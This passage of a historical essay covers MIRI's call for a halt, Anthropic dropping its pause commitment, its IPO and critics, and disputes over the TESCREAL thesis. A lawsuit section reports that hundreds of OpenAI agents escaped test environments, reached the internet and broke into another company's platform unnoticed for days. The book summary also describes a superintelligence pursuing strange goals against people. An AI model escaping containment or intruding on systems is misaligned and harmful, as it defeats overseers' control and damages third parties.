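MIRI survived but gave up on its original plan. In late 2020 it announced that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 it listed its priorities as policy, communications and research, in that order, and it soon stated explicitly that it wanted governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It had concluded that nobody would work out how to make superintelligence safe before somebody built it. In 2004 Yudkowsky had expected MIRI to build the first superintelligence, and in 2013 he was willing to let a sufficiently worried project do it, but he now thought nobody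 should.

He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they don't choose its goals.
2. Training can therefore produce goals that merely happened to go with good behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because it led them to food rich in energy, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories.
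3. A superintelligence with strange goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would lose any fight over those resources.
4. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one.

The book adds the first two steps to Bostrom's 2014 argument. Bostrom worried that programmers would specify a goal badly, but programmers who train a neural network don't specify its goal at all. As a remedy, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed an international treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

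Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, called the book science fiction as much as polemic, and traced it to Yudkowsky's fear of death and grief for his younger brother, who died at nineteen. This might explain why Yudkowsky cares so much, but it doesn't identify an error in the book's argument, and Watkins admits to not knowing whether AI will kill everyone. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, made the more useful objection that developers can test a model, retrain it and look for bad goals before it becomes powerful, whereas evolution could do none of this with people. The disagreement is largely about whether what developers learn from weaker systems will still hold for a superintelligence, which Amodei and Yudkowsky had already argued about in 2013.

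### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Safety groups that did not want a worldwide halt could still hope that a careful company would stop on its own when necessary. Anthropic had encouraged this hope in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards, or pause if it could not do so in time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar policies.

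Anthropic removed the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had already appeared.
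- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to economic growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. A study by the research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of protection against the theft of a model was not yet possible for anyone.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

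Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 for setting itself no real tests, led the work on the new version. He explained why a company could not determine from its tests when it should stop.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the promise had always been conditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the promise was binding.

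They describe Anthropic's options like this:

1. Keep the promise and really pause, which would mean falling behind and, in Anthropic's view, losing its ability to do safety research.
2. Keep the promise and use the exception, which would give Anthropic a reason to understate how much danger its models added.
3. Drop the promise, explain why, and publish regular reports on the risks.

They preferred the third, though their first reaction had been negative. But they acknowledged that governments can more easily ignore a company that reports high risk and releases the model anyway than one that stops work on a profitable product. They added that if Anthropic believes no company can act alone, it should push harder for regulation.

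According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had never trusted the policy. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that the policy had always put possible catastrophes ahead of the errors and misuse of existing chatbots, and that Anthropic was now dropping its "veneer of safety".

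Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but did not lower any safeguard already in force. People disagreed about how strong that promise had been. But Anthropic's claim to be different from its competitors depended heavily on such promises.

### The listing and the statement against Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock listing ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. That day more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, an idea Good had described in 1965. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

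*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That judgement depends partly on Anthropic's success, since a company has to be near the front of AI development to be the most likely to build a dangerous system first.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the companies' joint warning about extinction in 2023, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before the listing. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and condemn its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

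Several of the signatories come from this history, including Soares, Tegmark and Huw Price, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn. Thomas Dietterich, who received one of the 2015 safety grants, also signed, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter ethics team that Musk dismissed. The list also includes Émile Torres, one of the harshest critics of transhumanism and effective altruism, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

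The center accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, of dropping its commitment to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The accusation about the pause is accurate, with the qualification about the exception. The accusation about lobbying is incomplete. Anthropic did ask for changes to California's SB 1047 in 2024, but it then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it supported a narrower California law the next year.

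The signatories put the third point differently, accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". People can agree with that whether they think Anthropic wants too little regulation or too much, so the statement shows that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree on what it should do. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has also advised Musk's xAI, a competitor, for a token salary. The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it is the only one of these companies to present itself as a safety company.

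### Amodei's defence and the delayed training run

Amodei answered the critics on 30 November with a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He argued that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. He also argued that a careful company can make its rivals more careful.

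Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives recruitment as an example of what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

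The evidence for his theory is mixed. Other companies copied the Responsible Scaling Policy, and governments drew on such policies when they wrote laws. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors had not matched it, so the race to the top failed on the most important commitment.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

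In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project called the essay a step in the right direction. But he thought making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would probably not be enough. He wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiated an international slowdown with China.

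Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Like Lifland, he wants governments to slow AI down, and he proposed laws that would require companies to host outside evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. The two disagree about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, and therefore about whether America's lead over China leaves enough time to do so.

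### Two opposite complaints about effective altruism

While safety groups argued with Anthropic, critics asked whether effective altruism could still oppose the AI industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

Anthropic's leaders play down their connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, said in 2025 that she was no expert on it and thought the term a bit outdated. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds this hard to believe, since the couple's wedding website had said they were both excited about effective altruism. He also mentions a 2010 post in which Dario Amodei compared the value of preventing an adult's death with that of preventing an infant's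 while deciding where to give $10,000.

Shares now matter more than friendships. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the valuation in the listing, the company's pledge alone comes to

5% × $1.5 trillion = $75 billion,

or 2,500 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in 2017. Only part of the money will go to effective altruist causes, but Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and other AI companies to bring the movement tens of billions. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, regards that prospect as a danger in itself.

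If a government banned the training of larger models and Anthropic's shares fell by half, the charities would lose $37.5 billion. Even a donor who plans to give everything away has an unselfish reason to protect the share price if they believe the money will save many lives. That motive may be harder to notice and resist than self-interest.

Such a conflict doesn't always keep people quiet. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and an observer on its board, and his stake is worth billions. Yet *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article in which he worries that the company and AI in general are advancing too quickly for society to control. The Center for AI Safety led the campaign against Anthropic even though it had taken money from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded. These cases count against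 the claim that the movement's money buys silence, but we can infer little from them about employees, who risk their jobs if they speak out.

The Trump administration made the opposite complaint, that effective altruists were frightening the public and holding American AI back. After Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) explains the attacks as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they led to laws that might help China or hurt the stock market. The movement was an easy target because about 70% of its members lean left and many are young, male and highly educated.

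David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the charge as a claim that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. Large companies sometimes benefit from such rules, but that motive can't explain why people feared AI in the 1990s, when they had no AI company to protect, or why MIRI wants to shut down every AI company, including Anthropic.

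The attacks on effective altruism did not make the public less afraid of AI. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Within weeks of the department's slogan, the White House published an accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

### The companies' own warnings in court

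On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups cited the companies' warnings in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups were Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, 2026, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*). None of them came out of the old futurist networks.

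Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from AI companies and their leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 essay on machine intelligence, which recommended Bostrom's book, and his remark the same year that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

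Companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the plaintiffs are using the disclosures as admissions that the companies knowingly keep building unsafe products. The companies can reply that a warning about a future model does not prove that a present one breaks the law.

California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, but extinction would be a future harm. That may be why the complaint opens with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI did not find out for days.

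## How much did the networks cause?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a family of futurist movements started the race to AGI and still drives it. This is the strongest causal claim anyone has made about the networks in this history.

They argued this in a 2024 paper and named the family TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and rebuild it, and Goertzel wrote the modern movement's manifesto. Longtermists think the far future deserves great moral weight because most people who will ever live may live then.

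Torres worked among longtermists for years before deciding that the movement was dangerous. Gebru mainly wanted to write about AGI and eugenics. In a joint talk, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, they said they needed an acronym because almost every person in their draft had a long list of affiliations.

### The argument

Their argument has five main premises:

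1. The seven movements belong together. Each grew out of earlier ones, and they share a vision of radical abundance, very long life and settlement of the universe.
2. The same people appear in several of them, and some of those people are extremely rich.
3. Transhumanism, the oldest of the seven apart from cosmism's Russian roots, descends from twentieth-century eugenics. The old attitudes to race, disability and intelligence survive in the newer movements.
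4. Members regard a superintelligent AGI as the surest way to reach the future they want, and a badly made one as the likeliest way to lose it.
5. Members therefore founded and funded companies to build AGI, and the race between those companies is the result.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because its makers can't say what it should and shouldn't do. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead. That could be good advice even if their account of the history is wrong.

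The causal claim is stronger in some sources than in others. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls the ideologies "a central reason" why companies are trying to create AGI, but accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town*, Torres told Sirius (2023) that the ideology explains the race to AGI but not AI in general. According to Jaiswal, the paper also concedes that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. But in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres wrote that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

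The weaker version of the claim requires only that the networks were one important cause among several. The stronger version requires that people built the companies to reach utopia and would not have built them otherwise.

### Do the seven movements belong together?

The movements did share members. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians' mailing list before they helped to shape several of the later movements, and Goertzel knew both the Extropians and people at the Singularity Institute. Torres compares the movements to towns that have spread into one another until nobody can find the boundaries.

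However, Torres's test for membership is very easy to pass, because a "TESCREAList" is anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. Torres also describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, so anyone who holds one of those three views also counts as a transhumanist and passes the test. The second premise is then close to being true by definition. Torres counts Altman as a TESCREAList. Altman signed up with a company that preserves brains and put $180 million into a longevity start-up. Both are good evidence that he is interested in transhumanist goals, but they don't show that this interest led him to AGI.

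In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan makes a different objection, that Torres treats people who argue from the same premises as if they held the same beliefs. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks AI will be enormously beneficial and that delaying it causes deaths, while Yudkowsky wants to halt its development. Brennan says the two do share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the parties share, but the peasant couldn't use it to predict how either party will vote.

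Gebru and Torres answer that people who hope AGI will bring utopia and people who fear it will bring apocalypse want much the same future, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. OpenAI's founding gives this some support, since Musk and Altman started the company partly because they were afraid of AGI in Google's hands. But a theory that covers both building AGI and bombing data centres to prevent it can't explain by itself why someone chose to build it. In OpenAI's case, distrust of a competitor made the difference.

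James Hughes, the transhumanist who advised his colleagues in 2002 to emphasise safety and fairness, objects from the left. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh accuse Gebru and Torres of thinking like conspiracy theorists and of ignoring each movement's progressive wing. They were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). When Sirius, a former editor of a transhumanist magazine, raised the same point, Torres agreed that transhumanists vary widely and named Hughes as an example. But Torres said the label is meant to pick out the worst ideas, which had become the most influential, and that Hughes had little influence compared with Bostrom. Focusing on the most influential ideas is a reasonable way to choose a target for criticism, but a worse way to test whether a movement caused something, because it leaves out the members who had no effect.

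### Eugenics and Bostrom's email

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to change populations over generations by influencing who had children. In the second, from the later twentieth century, new technology raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation, with parents making the choices instead of governments. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, connects the two waves. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia, an online digest of their paper. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, goes further and blames surviving eugenicist attitudes for AI systems that harm marginalised groups.

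The best-known evidence that such attitudes survived is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, as a student in London. In a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would interpret the sentence. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* and the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell both quote the email.

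Torres found the email in the archive. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching there and published an apology on 9 January 2023. *Apology for an Old Email* calls the message disgusting and says that it did not represent his views then or now, and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He says that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care causes differences in cognitive capacity. He leaves it to people who know more about the subject to say whether genes also contribute. He denies supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favours giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

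Torres complains that Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence. The complaint is a little too strong, since Bostrom repudiated the whole email, but he did avoid saying whether he believed in a genetic difference. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose which extract of its findings to add to his apology.

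Torres also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, in which he considered whether humanity might become less intelligent if clever people had fewer children. Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow to matter before new technology arrived. His example of such technology was genetic engineering, so his answer won't satisfy people who regard that as eugenics too.

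This is relevant to how far people should trust Bostrom's judgement about which futures are desirable, but it is much weaker evidence about why companies build AGI. Bostrom didn't found an AGI company, and nobody has identified a decision at DeepMind or OpenAI that depended on a belief about race. The early Extropians whose routes into the group are known came through space colonies, cryonics, philosophy and programming. Huxley gave the movement its name, but that is weak evidence that the movement descended from his ideas. The causal argument also doesn't need the third premise, because transhumanists could have started the race to build AGI even if their movement had begun among people who had never heard of eugenics.

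### Does it matter where an idea came from?

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, applies the critics' own method to them. It groups them into a bundle with labels such as "Traditionalist" and "Localist", and traces the bundle to Catholic and royalist attacks on Calvinism. Even an accurate genealogy of this kind wouldn't show whether Gebru was right about language models.

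The historian Thomas Moynihan offers a more serious reply in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, although he doesn't mention TESCREAL. He finds the hope and fear of a perfected intelligence in Christian thought long before computers. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came to believe that technology was building a planetary brain and that the old mankind would have to make way for it. Late medieval theologians worried about a God whose power had no moral limits, in much the same terms as people now discuss a superintelligence with no regard for human values.

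Moynihan then asks whether such ancestry discredits the modern ideas, and compares the views of two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the belief in progress was only the Christian expectation of the last days in disguise, and so could not rightly be called modern. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people began to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. He added that they then asked too much of the new idea, because religion had taught them to expect answers about the purpose of history.

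Moynihan sides mostly with Blumenberg. He thinks old religious habits may distort the debate about AI, for example by encouraging the hope that a well-made AGI will settle every question permanently. But he insists that AI could be extremely dangerous. Moynihan has some stake in this conclusion, because he is a visiting researcher at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, though his affiliation doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

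Gebru and Torres don't rely only on the movement's history. They also cite recent remarks about IQ and approving references to Charles Murray, an American writer whom they call a racist. The history then suggests where to look for prejudice, but proof has to come from the recent remarks.

The fear of intelligent machines also has many sources outside transhumanism. Muehlhauser (2012) starts his timeline of the subject in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler warned that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on Earth and recommended giving machines up. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve to before computers existed, and complain that people who discuss AI's future rarely look back further than the 1940s. Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that the mathematician John von Neumann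 considered and rejected the possibility of runaway AI in the mid-1940s. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came very close to Bostrom's worry about badly chosen goals when he warned that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

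Butler and Wiener warned that machines might become dangerous without getting the idea from transhumanists, but Butler didn't found an institute and Wiener didn't recruit donors. The networks may have mattered because they found money and staff to work on a problem that others had only written about. That would be enough to support the weaker version of Gebru and Torres's claim.

### Other explanations for the race

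Computer scientists wanted to build general intelligence from the start of AI research. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, assumed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart write in *Unsocial Intelligence* that dreams of machines rivalling human intelligence have shaped the field since it began. This early history is compatible with the networks also having had an influence. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the Dartmouth proposal for the goal of general intelligence, and it cites Gebru and Torres among the scholars who question the motives behind that goal.

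By the 2000s, though, most researchers had moved to narrower problems. Predictions like Simon's had failed, funding had collapsed twice, and talking about human-level AI could damage a researcher's career. The old ambition explains why AGI already existed as a goal, but not why anyone would fund it in 2010.

Then neural networks started to work much better. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their program could list five possible objects for each picture, and the list missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained the network on two graphics cards designed for video games. The bidding for researchers that led to DeepMind's sale began within months.

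None of the three researchers came from the futurist networks. Gebru accepts this in the Truthdig talk, where she says that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were outside the bundle and that the race grew from a merger between people who knew deep learning and people who wanted AGI. This is the most convincing form of the argument, and it differs from the version in which the movement started the race on its own. The people who wanted AGI brought an unusually ambitious plan for using the working method that the deep learning researchers supplied.

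Companies also had obvious commercial motives, and talk of AGI is useful to them whether or not they believe in it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such talk gives the race "a veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't succeed, another will. Altman used similar reasoning in his 2015 email to Musk. Executives can also use AGI to attract investors and ambitious researchers, so a speech about a glorious future is poor evidence of why a company exists. Gebru sees no conflict between ideology and commercial motives, and describes the ideology as a secular religion that suits large corporations and billionaires very well.

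Belief explains more about the first AGI companies than about the later race. It is hard to tell whether people acted from belief or for profit when they had both reasons, but the two were easiest to separate before 2012, when AGI offered almost no prospect of a product. Hassabis couldn't interest ordinary investors then, and Legg had worked on machine intelligence for years in an unfashionable part of the field. By 2019, when Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI, a company with no interest in the singularity had plenty of reason to invest.

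### Meta and DeepSeek

Companies with weak or late ties to the networks, such as Meta, provide another check on how much the networks caused. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence. He told an interviewer that Meta's future products needed it, and that stating the goal was important because many of the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight".

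Meta has some ties to the networks. Its new group recruited heavily from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Thiel sat on its board from 2005 to 2022, though he left before the company changed course. But in 2017 Zuckerberg publicly called Musk's warnings about AI irresponsible, and LeCun, Meta's most senior AI scientist, thought fears of superintelligence were mistaken. By 2024 ChatGPT had shown that language models could attract a huge audience. Competition for customers and researchers is enough to explain Meta's decision, even if transhumanism had no influence on it.

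DeepSeek is an even better test. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou, China, in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, and none of the donors or institutes in this history funded it. He has said from the beginning that its goal is AGI, and he told Chinese interviewers that his motive was mainly curiosity.

The title of DeepSeek's first paper on its language models includes the word "longtermism". A researcher searching company documents for TESCREAL vocabulary would count this as a match. But in Chinese business, people commonly use the corresponding phrase to praise patience and long-term investment, without referring to trillions of future people. There is no sign that DeepSeek took the idea from futurist or transhumanist networks.

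Torres might reply that people can pick up the beliefs without joining the networks. Asked how many people in Silicon Valley accept the whole bundle, Torres told Sirius that many wouldn't use the word "transhumanist" but that such ideas were "the water that these people swim in". That is plausible for California. But if even a company with no ties to the networks counts as evidence for the theory because the ideas are everywhere, no company could count against it.

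Both cases are late. Zuckerberg and Liang had already seen what OpenAI could do, and DeepSeek's engineers built on methods that American researchers had published. The two companies show that by 2023 a firm could join the race for ordinary commercial or scientific reasons, but we can't infer from them whether the race would have begun when it did without DeepMind or OpenAI.

### Six people and six organisations

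Gebru says in the Truthdig talk that members of the seven movements "all go to the same conferences". A small affiliation network, which records who belonged to what, shows what such evidence can and cannot prove. A 1 in the table means the person posted on the list, spoke at a Summit, or founded, funded, formally advised or took money from the organisation.

| | Extropians' list | Singularity Institute | Summits | DeepMind | Future of Life Institute | OpenAI | Total |
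| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bostrom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Thiel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Tallinn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Legg | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Musk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| People | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 21 |

The evidence for each column is uneven:

- Extropians' list: Yudkowsky and Bostrom posted there for years. A 0 means only that there is no known post, because any of the others could have read the list in silence.
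- Singularity Institute: Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Thiel and Tallinn were major donors. Bostrom was an adviser. Legg won a prize from its Canadian branch, which Torres put at $100,000 in the interview with Sirius, although the prize was $10,000.
- Summits: Yudkowsky and Thiel helped to start them, and Bostrom, Legg and Tallinn spoke. Musk doesn't appear among the speakers.
- DeepMind: Legg co-founded it, and Thiel, Tallinn and Musk invested. Yudkowsky made an introduction but had no position or shares.
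- Future of Life Institute: Tallinn co-founded it, Musk gave it $10 million, and Bostrom joined its scientific advisory board, according to Truthdig. Yudkowsky and Legg took part in its 2015 conference, and Legg helped to organise it, but neither had a role in the institute itself.
- OpenAI: Musk co-founded it, and OpenAI named Thiel among its donors at the launch. Truthdig describes him as joining Musk and Altman to start it, which gives him a larger part.

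Two people share a membership when both have a 1 in the same column. A column with n people therefore contains n(n − 1)/2 shared memberships. Across the six columns, from left to right, that makes

1 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 31.

The six people look like a very close group, since 14 of the 15 pairs among them share at least one membership. Only Yudkowsky and Musk share none.

Removing the Summits cuts the number of shared memberships from 31 to 21. The same 14 pairs remain connected, because the five people at the Summits also had ties to the Singularity Institute, which ran the events. But the number of connected pairs understates the Summits' influence. One Summit led to DeepMind's first large investment, which doesn't appear in the table because Hassabis, who went there to meet Thiel, isn't included.

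The result also depends on two doubtful entries. If Legg's prize and Bostrom's advisory role don't count, the Singularity Institute's column falls from five people to three, and from 10 shared memberships to 3. The total is then 24 with the Summits and 14 without them. Removing the Summits would then leave three pairs unconnected: Yudkowsky and Legg, Bostrom and Thiel, and Bostrom and Legg. The table would so miss the link between Yudkowsky and Legg, whose 2008 argument was one of the most revealing in this history.

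The table also can't show what people said to each other. A shared membership counts the same whether one person persuaded the other, argued with them or never met them. The table doesn't account for dates either, so a prize awarded before DeepMind existed looks the same as a donation made years later.

The choice of rows is an even bigger problem, since these six people are in the table because they are famous for their connections. If Sutskever were added, he would get a single 1, for OpenAI, which would make him the least important person in the table by this count. But he helped to win the 2012 contest and then led OpenAI's research, so he probably did more than most of the six to make large neural networks succeed.

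### DeepMind without the ties

Estimating the networks' effect requires imagining each company's history without them. If the Singularity Institute had never existed and Legg had read neither Yudkowsky nor Kurzweil, Hassabis would still have wanted to build AI and taken a doctorate in neuroscience. But he might not have found a partner who had spent years defining machine intelligence and expected it within decades. He would also have lacked his easiest way to reach Thiel.

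Mallaby may be right that nobody else would have paid in 2010, but even unlikely alternatives add up. Suppose the founders could have approached three other investors over the next two years, each with an independent 20% chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one would have agreed is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

The odds are invented, but they show that someone might have agreed even if "almost everybody would have refused." After the 2012 contest, the founders' chances would have improved quickly.

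Without the networks, a company similar to DeepMind would most likely have appeared two or three years later, or a research group with some of the same people would have formed inside Google. Either could eventually have produced programs that learned to play games. It is less likely that the founders would have made safety conditions part of a sale. Suleyman might still have wanted oversight, but only people who take AGI seriously would see the point of a board to oversee it. The conditions in the actual sale had little visible effect, so the networks probably changed DeepMind's timing more than its later behaviour.

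### OpenAI without the ties

If DeepMind had started later, OpenAI's history would have been different too. Musk and Altman would have had much less to fear in 2015 if Google hadn't bought a company whose declared goal was AGI. Musk might not have heard the warning about superintelligence from Hassabis, and neither he nor Altman would have had Bostrom's book to recommend. Altman had been interested in AI since he was a student and might well have backed an AI start-up, though probably an ordinary one.

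OpenAI therefore seems to be the company whose founding in 2015 depended most on the earlier ties. The ties also affected its structure. Founders who expected to make a normal product would have had little reason to choose a nonprofit, limit investors' returns or promise to help a safety-conscious rival. Commercial pressure later weakened much of this structure, and the promise to help a rival has never really been tested.

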